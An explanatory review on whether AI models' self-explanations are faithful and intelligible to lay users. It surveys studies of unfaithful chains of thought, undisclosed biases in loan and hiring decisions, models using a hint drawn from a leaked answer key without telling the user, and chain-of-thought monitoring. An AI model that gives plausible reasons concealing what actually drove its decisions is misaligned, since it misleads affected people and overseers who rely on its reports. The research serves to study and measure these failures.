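# Faithfulness and intelligibility when AI models explain their own decisions to lay users

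## What makes an explanation faithful, and what makes it intelligible

Lenders, employers and public agencies use AI language models, programs that generate text, to help make decisions about people. Such models also answer or refuse requests and recommend products and treatments. When an affected person asks for the reasons, the model will almost always give some. Researchers judge those reasons separately on faithfulness, meaning whether they are the ones that led to the decision, and on intelligibility, meaning whether an ordinary reader can follow and use them.

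An explanation can be intelligible without being faithful. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Google's model Gemma 3 27B act as a loan officer. It rejected an invented applicant who earned $197,930 a year, had a credit score of 743 and wanted $73,937 for a vacation. Its reasoning was easy to follow. It wrote that a vacation is a discretionary expense, which made the request a "significant red flag" and suggested poor financial priorities. The researchers also gave the model a more formally worded version with the same figures and the same vacation, in which "I've been pretty good about handling my money" became "I have been diligently managing my finances". The model approved this version, writing that the applicant's financial strength outweighed the concern about the vacation.

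If the lender had passed on the model's reasoning, the applicant would have had a clear reason for the rejection but still not known what kept him from getting the loan. The vacation appeared in both versions of the application, so it may have counted a little against each, but it cannot explain why the decisions differed. A single pair could be a fluke, since models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. Across 1,490 applications, though, the formal version won approval 4.4 percentage points more often, and when the wording flipped the decision, the model cited tone as a factor only 2.4% of the time. The effect is small, and an applicant reading the model's reasons would have almost no chance of discovering it. Researchers use the term "counterfactual" for a version of an input that has been changed to see whether the decision changes too.

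### Faithful, plausible, intelligible

A faithful explanation accurately reports what led the model to its decision. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compares the factors that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. An explanation can therefore be unfaithful if it names a factor that did not matter or leaves out one that did.

A plausible explanation convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. An intelligible explanation is one that a reader without technical training can understand and use correctly. The most important reader here is the lay user, a person affected by a decision who is an expert in neither AI nor the subject of the decision. An explanation can convince readers who don't understand it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms that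 may convince a lay reader, while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning.

Faithfulness and intelligibility vary independently, so an explanation can have both, either one, or neither. The vacation reason was intelligible but unfaithful. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) includes a public-housing case in which the reason was both intelligible and faithful. The decision followed fixed US federal rules, and a language model only wrote the explanation, which was that the family's net assets exceeded the $100,000 limit. The explanation was faithful because the limit exists, the family was over it, and that alone barred admission.

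An explanation can also be accurate but useless to the person who gets it. Feature attribution, a method that scores how much each part of an input contributed to a decision, might yield several hundred numbers, one for each word of an application. Even if every number were right, few applicants could do anything with them. Attempts to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations produce results that are even harder to use. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that only people with advanced expertise can read them.

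The reason codes for mortgage denials can be neither faithful nor intelligible. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, asked four small open models to approve or deny real US mortgage applications and to pick their reasons from nine standard codes, among them "employment history" and "other". The application data included no employment history, so a model that chose that code cited a factor it had no data on. An applicant can't learn anything useful from "other". None of the nine codes mentions the neighbourhood, but when the researchers changed only the neighbourhood data, the models tended to attach more codes, and different ones, to the same denied applicant in the area with more minority residents. With one model, applications from mostly Hispanic areas of New York received an average of 2.46 codes, compared with 2.27 for the same applications placed in mostly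 white areas.

### How a model comes to state a reason

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each to fit all the text before it. It produces a decision such as "reject" in this way. If the applicant then asks why, the model takes in the application, its own decision and the question, and generates an explanation by the same process, without access to information about how it reached the decision. This is the first reason Herrewijnen and colleagues give for doubting such explanations.

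A self-explanation is a model's own account of its decision. A post-hoc explanation is any explanation produced after the decision, and it may still be right, just as a person asked later can remember correctly. It is a rationalisation when it offers good-sounding reasons that did not cause the decision.

Many models also write out their working before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. Asked how many apples John has left after giving away two of his five, the model first writes that he started with five, then that five minus two is three, and then gives the answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, these steps can influence the answer, because each new piece of text depends on the text before it. They can still leave things out. In the loan case, the reasoning about the vacation came before the rejection but did not mention the tone of the application.

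Companies often hide the chain of thought from users and show them a shortened version, called a reasoning summary. The chain of thought may have left out a factor that mattered to the decision, and the summary may leave out more.

Self-explanations still carry real information about what a model will do, though parts of them are unreliable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour on related inputs. With the best models, reading the self-explanation corrected roughly a third of the predictions that observers, which were also AI models, otherwise got wrong. But *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) found that four leading models reported less strain after using a tool described as restoring their equilibrium, even though the tool did nothing to help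 with the impossible task they had been given.

### Three answers to "why?"

Explaining a decision is difficult partly because the user's question can be ambiguous. Someone who asks "Why was I turned down?" may want to know the cause, the justification or the rule, and a true answer to one of these questions may be a poor answer to another.

A cause is anything that helped produce the decision, such as the casual wording in the loan case. A justification gives reasons why a decision is right. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) notes that a justification need not aim to describe the actual decision-making process. "A loan of this size for a holiday is a poor risk" is a justification, and a loan officer might defend it well. Philosophers draw a similar line for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates the reasons that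 favour an act from the reasons for which someone acts. People, too, often offer only justifications, and may not know their own motives. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) concedes this but argues that it doesn't excuse AI systems, which should meet a higher standard.

Officials may explain a decision by citing a rule, such as one that makes applicants with net assets over $100,000 ineligible. The rule justifies the decision by stating what is permitted, required or forbidden. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) draws on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer to make the point that a reason usually invokes a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. This generality lets an applicant ask whether the agency treats other people the same way.

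The rule a system cites is sometimes also the cause of its decision. Early expert systems, built before machine learning became dominant, ran on hand-written rules, and many explained their decisions by displaying those rules. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that this proved inadequate and that developers began adding justifications. But the rule displayed was at least the one the program had run, whereas a language model that makes a decision itself can quote the correct regulation word for word after deciding on some other basis.

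### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers working on language models take the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). The terms are older, and the paper traces talk of "faithful" interpretability back to 1985. Jacovi and Goldberg objected that other researchers confused the two properties, often without saying which one they had measured. They considered a system in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on human-written explanations, produces text about it. The text will sound right, but nothing ties it to what the first component did.

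They thought it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that asking people whether an explanation seems good cannot establish that it is faithful. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility instead. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words and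 would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reasoned.

They also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates a complicated process and so loses information, which means a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They called the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. Researchers still disagree about how to build such measures.

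In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) applied the distinction to models that explain themselves, and argued that training tilts them towards plausibility. Models first learn from trillions of words and word fragments of human writing, which teaches them to produce what a person would plausibly write, including explanations. Developers then train them on people's ratings of their responses, which makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. Raters see the text but not the computation behind it, so a coherent, helpful-sounding reason earns the same reward whether or not it accurately describes that computation.

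The paper argues for this but reports no experiment to support it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, later tested the mechanism on two small Llama models. In one set-up, they gave a model algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, which they told it not to use. They then trained the larger model on the preferences of a reward model, a program that stands in for the human rater and likewise sees only text. In seven of eight comparisons, which included a similar test with gender stereotypes, the model came to depend more on the forbidden material, while its admissions of using it rose more slowly or fell. Because the set-ups were designed to create this conflict, the result confirms that the incentive exists but does not show how strongly it acts on large commercial models.

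Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju argue that some explanations need not be faithful. They describe a model that predicts epilepsy and cites blood counts and serotonin levels while really relying on the day of the week of the appointment. A doctor reassured by the medical language might accept the prediction even when it is wrong, which is called overreliance. Their other example is a student who asks for the value of 5!, that is, 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The model may have memorised 120, but saying so would teach the student nothing, so they recommend the plausible explanation. This is sound advice for a student who wants to understand factorials rather than the model, but it doesn't show that a plausible explanation is enough for a person refused a loan, who is asking about the decision.

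### What the reader wants to do with it

That person may want an explanation for several reasons. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, named three: to understand a decision, to contest it and to alter it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) supports a fourth, to judge whether the decision is right, since people may want to check that a decision was lawful, fair and accurate even when it went their way. Changing one's situation and contesting the decision are both forms of recourse, meaning what an affected person can do to get a different decision.

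The family that was refused public housing shows why a single text struggles to serve all of these purposes. "Your assets exceed the limit" is enough to begin understanding the refusal. But the family also owned a home it could live in, which the rules treated as a separate bar to admission. If it brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again. The explanation was true and clear, but it failed as advice. Arunkumar V found that this is the normal result where several independent rules apply. In six of the seven rule systems he examined, citing one correct reason left the person with no way to succeed in at least 95% of such denials.

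To judge the decision, the family would instead need the rule itself, the figure the agency held for its assets, and some idea of how the agency treats similar families. A good justification can sometimes settle whether an outcome is right, even if the justification played no part in producing it. But it doesn't help someone who suspects that the real cause was their name or neighbourhood, because they need to know what led to the decision.

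Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* that advice on how to get a different result assumes the decision is valid, whereas a challenge assumes it may be wrong. To challenge a decision, a person needs evidence that the agency recorded a fact incorrectly, that it ignored a fact that should have overruled the others, or that equally good models disagree about the case. "Your assets exceed the limit" contains no such evidence, and neither does a complete list of changes that would lead to a different result. A family told to sell its home may do so without ever learning that the agency had the wrong figure for its savings.

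An explanation that tried to serve every purpose would have to give the main reason for the decision, every other obstacle, the data on file and the grounds for a challenge, and many lay readers would struggle to follow it. The parts most likely to be left out are those that would help someone challenge the decision because, as Freiesleben and colleagues observe, decision makers often have little incentive to give people evidence to use against them.

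## Why a model's stated reasons can differ from what moved it

The loan model that rejected the casually worded application cited the vacation but not the tone, which influenced the decision. This kind of omission is the simplest way a stated reason can differ from the real one. A model can also construct reasons to fit an answer, settle on an answer before writing any reasoning, or describe a computation it cannot observe. One explanation can have several of these faults, and none of them requires an intention to deceive.

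### Influences that go unmentioned

Researchers usually study what models leave out of their explanations by adding a known influence to the prompt. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

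*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reported an influential early version of this test. The researchers planted cues, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure, and the models' answers moved towards the cue while their written reasoning didn't mention it. Even *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an online essay that disputes the pessimistic reading of this research, accepts that the result rules out the simplest account, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

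Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint had changed a model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Chen and colleagues also studied training that rewards a model only for its final answers. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), this training improved acknowledgment early on, and then the gains stopped.

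Young ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models, pairing each of 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it.

These figures are much higher than 25% and 39%, but much of the difference may come from the studies' methods. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in Young's, where the hints were more explicit and the AI model that judged the reasoning applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. Judging the same cases by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models and hints within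 one study than for stating how often models leave out what influenced them.

Wrong hints may also be the easiest to detect in a model's stated reasoning. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps when a hint agrees with the rest of the model's reasoning, the model has no conflict to resolve in writing.

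Influences on real assistants seldom look like exam hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with cues about the user's own leanings. The cues came either in the user's message or through a tool, which is a program the model calls to fetch data such as email or browsing history. Some cues plainly summarized the user's views, while others were raw material from which the model had to infer them. The researchers kept only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the cue, then examined the answers that sided with the user.

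All fifteen models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the cue came through a tool rather than the user's message, and when it was implied rather than stated. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. The researchers asked eleven of the models to identify the preference in each text, and they were right more than 80% of the time, so missed cues alone do not explain the gap. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. An assistant that searches a person's email before recommending a product works under the conditions in which these models disclosed least.

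### Whether every influence has to appear

Some researchers reject the standard behind these tests, which counts an unmentioned hint as unfaithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this standard assumes a model's internal computation can be cleanly turned into a step-by-step account. A chain of thought might leave out an influence and still report accurately on the rest.

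*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, points out that a model can absorb a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in its chain of thought. METR gave models math problems they could not solve, along with clues of varying difficulty, some of which took several steps to decode. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the decoding steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate AI model, which saw the problem and the response but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases where the solver had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine solutions.

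This result is good evidence that people who monitor models for misconduct can learn a great deal from a chain of thought, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know the reason for a decision. METR's looser standard accepts any chain of thought that shows the main steps, and one of its illustrations passes even though the imaginary model says the clue's numbers came from a dream. An overseer would notice that something was wrong, but an applicant would be misled about where the reason came from. The result is also strongest for influences that require some reasoning, and a model can react to a name or a tone of voice without writing out any steps.

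Such influences also appear in decisions about people when nobody plants a hint. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They had an AI model read a few sample applications and list factors that might matter. They then had a model write paired versions of many applications, differing in one factor at a time, and checked whether the decisions differed more than chance would explain. They reported a factor only if the deciding model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

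Religion influenced Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, but the model usually didn't cite it as a reason. In one case, two applications differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation, and the model rejected one and approved the other. It called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but wrote in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the versions with a minority religion were approved 3.7 percentage points more often, and the model cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In a hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender, and one favoured Spanish speakers for a software job that had no language requirement.

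A model's explanation can also mention a factor without acknowledging that it affected the decision. Explanations from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographic details far more often than the other models' did, but in loan cases they dismissed these details as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The researchers counted a dismissal as a mention, so their results would exclude a factor that Grok dismissed even if it had changed the decision. Their method also misses any factor that the first AI model fails to list, and the rewritten applications may differ in unintended ways. The researchers discarded 42% of the candidate factors for that reason. The results are a partial list of small effects, mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points.

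### Mentioned in the thinking, missing from the answer

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, compares the thinking and final answers of twelve open-weight models in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Words connected with the hint appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

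The table sets these omissions beside the results of *Lie to Me* for the five hints that consisted of added text.

| What the hint claimed | Chain of thought acknowledged it (AI judge) | Thinking mentioned it, answer did not (keyword search) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 55.4% |
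| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 62.7% |

Models that followed a hint from a professor often cited the professor to the user. When the hint came from a stolen answer key, they usually mentioned the source in their chain of thought but left it out of their answer. The models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B left them out of the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

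Young's keyword search misses paraphrases, and some of the keywords, such as "consistent" and "evaluation", are common in ordinary reasoning, so the much longer thinking texts may contain them by accident. The prompts also asked the models to select an answer but not to say what had influenced it, so some omissions may be due to brevity. Young suggests that if developers reward only the final answer during training, a model may learn to leave out of it anything that looks suspicious, but keep the same material in the thinking because it helps the model reach the answer. The experiment did not test that explanation. Whatever the reason for an omission, users who see only the answer are not told about the influence.

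### Reasons built backwards from the answer

Someone who knows the answer they want can often find steps that lead to it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a model doing this. Anthropic's researchers had developed a way to follow parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they gave the model a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. They also told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply by five, so the model divided 4 by five internally and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Its written explanation presented the cosine as a step toward the answer, although the model had worked it out from the answer it was given.

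Without the suggested answer, the model sometimes wrote that it had used a calculator, but the researchers found no trace of that calculation. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the internal steps matched the written ones. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that people needed hours to interpret each case. The method can show that backwards reasoning happens, but it can't measure how often.

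In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in ordinary questions that didn't suggest an answer. They built 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. One pair they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, the model correctly answered no, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it didn't mention the hemispheres, wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to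 the second.

The researchers call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that a leaning towards yes or no shapes the answer and the model writes reasons to fit. Sometimes the model changed the facts instead of the argument, such as by giving the same film different release dates in the two versions. Across fifteen models from 2024 and 2025, the share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking allowance. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type.

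More thinking did not always make explanations more faithful. When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking limit from 1,024 word fragments to 64,000, the share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. On some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information, the model now wrote more and made up reasons for an answer.

Another possible explanation for these results is that the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls, and those facts then produce the answer in the ordinary way. The researchers concede that they have not settled whether the recalled facts or the leaning towards an answer came first. They favour rationalisation because the changes in facts and arguments were systematic, and because they could partly read the leaning from the model's internal states before the reasoning began. Users would have little chance of noticing either problem,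 because they normally ask only one of the two questions and each answer looks coherent on its own.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

If a model has already settled on its answer when it starts reasoning, the steps it writes may not affect that answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by cutting off a model's chain of thought after each sentence and asking for the answer immediately. If the answer stays the same wherever they cut, the sentences after the cut did not determine it. Those sentences could still be true, since a model could settle on an answer early and then accurately explain why. Lanham and colleagues make the same point, and add that reasoning that does affect the answer may be unfaithful in other ways.

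More recently, Boppana and colleagues (2026) read models' internal states as the models wrote and found that they often committed to an answer early. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes the text that follows as "performative", because the model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed.

How much a model's written reasoning affects its answer depends heavily on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that small models had answered correctly, put an error into one step of each model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. On school mathematics problems, Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, and usually carried on as if the error were not there. It followed the error 22.3% of the time on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning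 tasks. The kind of error explained little of the difference. Changed numbers, for example, led the model to a wrong answer about sixteen times as often on hard arithmetic as on the school problems.

A second small model showed the same pattern. A third, which had reasoning training, followed errors less often on all tasks and varied less between tasks. Jia and Mu measured only whether the text constrains the answer, and such text can still misreport the rest of the computation. But their result agrees with METR's that the more a model needs its written steps, the more a reader can learn from them.

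A decision such as "reject" may be relatively easy for a model, because it can produce one without writing any steps. Written reasoning probably still affects the decision. The hiring biases in *Biases in the Blind Spot* were 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 in an earlier study of the same résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues note that this difference is consistent with the earlier study's finding that written reasoning reduces bias.

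### Describing a computation the model cannot observe

A model may sometimes have no correct account of its reasoning to give. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found that it used two routes in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. The model combined the two to get 95. But when asked how it had done this, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

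That is the method children learn at school, and it gives the right result, but the researchers saw the model use a different one. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Human writing contains many explanations of carrying the 1, so the model learned to produce them. That writing doesn't describe the model's own methods, which it developed during training.

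Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a true explanation of a model's output would have to draw on the model's training data, its internal settings or its internal activity while producing that output. If the model has no access to any of these, its explanation cannot reflect them. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they appear to describe. In Sarkar's view, including the request for an explanation in the original question may produce a better-argued answer, but the explanation is still not a report on how the model produced that answer.

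Sarkar still sees value in the texts because they can help people think critically about an answer. Sarkar proposes that the model display a notice that it cannot explain its own behaviour, followed by arguments for and against the output, clearly labelled as not being an explanation of it.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, reaches a similar but more cautious position about text written before the answer. Wang compares three views: that the written steps are the reasoning, that they help mainly by giving the model more computation, and that the reasoning happens in internal states that the text only partly reflects. Wang considers the last the best supported, partly because researchers can improve a model's reasoning by altering its internal states without any written steps. But Wang allows exceptions, chiefly systems that have to calculate the answer from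 the written steps, for instance with a separate program.

Sarkar's argument shows that a model's explanation is not guaranteed to match its computation, but it doesn't rule out that the two sometimes match. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, observers predicted models' behavior better after reading the models' self-explanations. Sarkar's argument relies heavily on the premise that no information about the computation reaches the explanation, and two groups of experiments have tested this premise directly.

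Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour and had it make the same predictions. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests that it drew on something the records did not contain, but the advantage held only for simple tasks. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. These results suggest that models have some access to their own states, but they do not show that a model can report why it rejected an application, which would require it to identify causes, not just detect that something is present.

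Other tests suggest that models may not know what their decisions depend on. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked models to rewrite an input just enough to change their own decision. The models tended to edit either far more than necessary or too little to change the decision. A model with that knowledge should have done better. Training may be part of the reason, since it rewards models for predicting human text and solving problems, not for learning where their own decisions would change.

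In Szeider's experiment, four models reported less strain after using a useless "equilibrium" tool. Their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points on a seven-point scale, and the tool's description alone was enough to produce the drop. In two of the models, the effect persisted even when they were instructed to treat such language as cosmetic. The reports may have been inaccurate, or the description may have changed some internal state that the models then reported correctly. Szeider points out that in either case the reports would be a poor guide to progress on the task.

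Models appear to have some self-knowledge, but it is narrow and unreliable, and readers cannot tell from an explanation when the model is using it. *Mind the Gap* tested explanations from models of many sizes on three classification tasks and found that the explanations largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully match the models' own reasoning. A model's claim that it carried the 1 when adding is convincing because a person would do the sum that way, but it is wrong about how the model did it.

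### How people compare

People also give reasons that did not move them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

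In a choice-blindness experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give a person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made. Some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means making up an account without knowing that it is made up.

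Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases work out a sensible reason for someone to act that way, rather than looking inward. They argued that people do this using ideas they share with everyone around them, which is why outsiders guess much the same reasons. Anthropic's account of the addition example is close to this, since the model explained the sum the way the people who wrote its training text would have. The likeness is limited because a person can often remember a deliberate choice, including the options they weighed and what they hoped to achieve. Nisbett and Wilson's critics have objected that trivial choices between identical stockings reveal little about deliberate ones.

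A model is also easier to check than a loan officer, and this difference is more useful to someone refused a loan. Unlike a loan officer, a model can be asked to judge 2,500 applications, each in two versions that differ in a single factor, with no memory of one version when it reads the other. Researchers used this method to find that religion affected the model's decisions, though the model's stated reasons usually left it out.

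## How faithfulness is measured

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that models are too complex for people to analyse by hand, so researchers cannot compare an explanation directly with the true reasons for a decision. Every test of faithfulness is therefore indirect. Researchers predict how the model should behave in other cases if its explanation is accurate, then test those predictions. For example, if the explanation attributes a loan refusal to the applicant's vacation, the same application without the vacation should do better.

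*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) separates two properties that such tests can measure. Explanatory faithfulness means that an explanation reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness means that the decision also depended on the text of the explanation. Lanham and colleagues measured causal faithfulness by cutting a chain of thought short and checking whether the answer changed. Reasons written after a refusal could not have influenced it, so they can have only explanatory faithfulness.

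With no known correct answers to test against, some researchers use expert judgements of faithfulness. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), experts labelled more than 1,000 chains of thought by four models as faithful or unfaithful and marked the steps that supported each verdict. These labels are informed opinions, because the experts could not directly observe how the models reached their answers. If the labels are roughly right, an AI judge can tell little about faithfulness from the text alone. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had an AI model judge a Qwen3 model's reasoning. It scored between 44% and 67% on the benchmark's four sets of questions, where guessing would score 50%. Their own detector, which uses a model's internal states, averaged about 75% across those four sets and a fifth. But they trained it on labelled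 examples, so it may reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

### Changing a factor in the input

The hint experiments and the paired loan applications both worked by changing the input and checking whether the explanation mentioned what had changed the decision. In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues ran a simple version of this test by inserting random words. Most of these words don't affect the decision, so this version reveals little about the factors an applicant would care about.

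Matton tests concepts, such as a patient's age or an applicant's occupation, instead of single words. An AI model first lists the concepts in a question and the other values each could take. Researchers then change one concept at a time and measure its actual effect on the answers of the model being tested. They also measure how often that model's explanations, for the original question and the changed versions, imply that the concept affected the answer. The closer these two sets of scores are, the more faithful the explanations. In the loan case, tone would have a small but real effect and an implied effect close to zero.

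Changing one concept at a time can produce unrealistic people. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives examples from Matton's method, including an executive who still earned less than $3,000 a month and a cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. A model's response to such a person may reveal little about how it treats real people. Single changes also miss factors that matter only in combination.

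### The self-consistency check

Madsen and colleagues had the model propose the change itself. They asked Meta's Llama 2 70B whether a candidate with a biology degree was a good fit for a senior software engineering job, and it answered no. They then asked it to edit the résumé, in five words or fewer, so that it would answer yes. It replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. When they gave it the edited résumé in a new session, it answered yes, so the explanation passed. The new session was essential because, with the request still in its context, the model might have answered yes just to comply.

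The researchers applied the same idea to two other kinds of explanation. In one, the model listed the words it needed to classify a text, and the researchers replaced those words with a marker reading "redacted". In the other, the model made the redactions itself. An explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the remaining text, and the researchers let it answer "unknown" when it couldn't.

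The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. On film reviews, edits were most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral 7B and redactions for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's edits were faithful only on film reviews, while its word lists were faithful only on two of the other three tasks. These 2023 models are long out of date, but the results are still a reason to test explanations on the task people will use them for, since a good score on one task did not guarantee a good score on another.

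Madsen and colleagues consider a failed check less informative than a passed one, because a different wording or another attempt might have produced a faithful explanation. They still treat a failure under even one ordinary wording as a serious problem. Lay users ask in their own words and may not question the explanation they get.

An explanation can pass this check without giving the main reason for the decision. Changing the degree on the résumé to computer science was enough to reverse the rejection, but the new degree may have made up for some weakness other than the biology degree. A model that redacted an entire text would also pass, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. The check works only on explanations that make a specific claim, so it cannot test one like "Your profile was not a strong match."

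### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can test an explanation written in ordinary prose by checking whether it helps an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases, as it should if the stated reasons are accurate. The observer sees one case, the model's decision on it and a slightly different second case, and predicts the decision on the second. The observer then predicts that decision again after reading the model's explanation of the first. The researchers compare both predictions with the model's actual decision.

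The raw improvement is hard to compare between observers, because one who already predicts well has little room to improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides it by the largest improvement possible and calls the result Normalized Simulatability Gain:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

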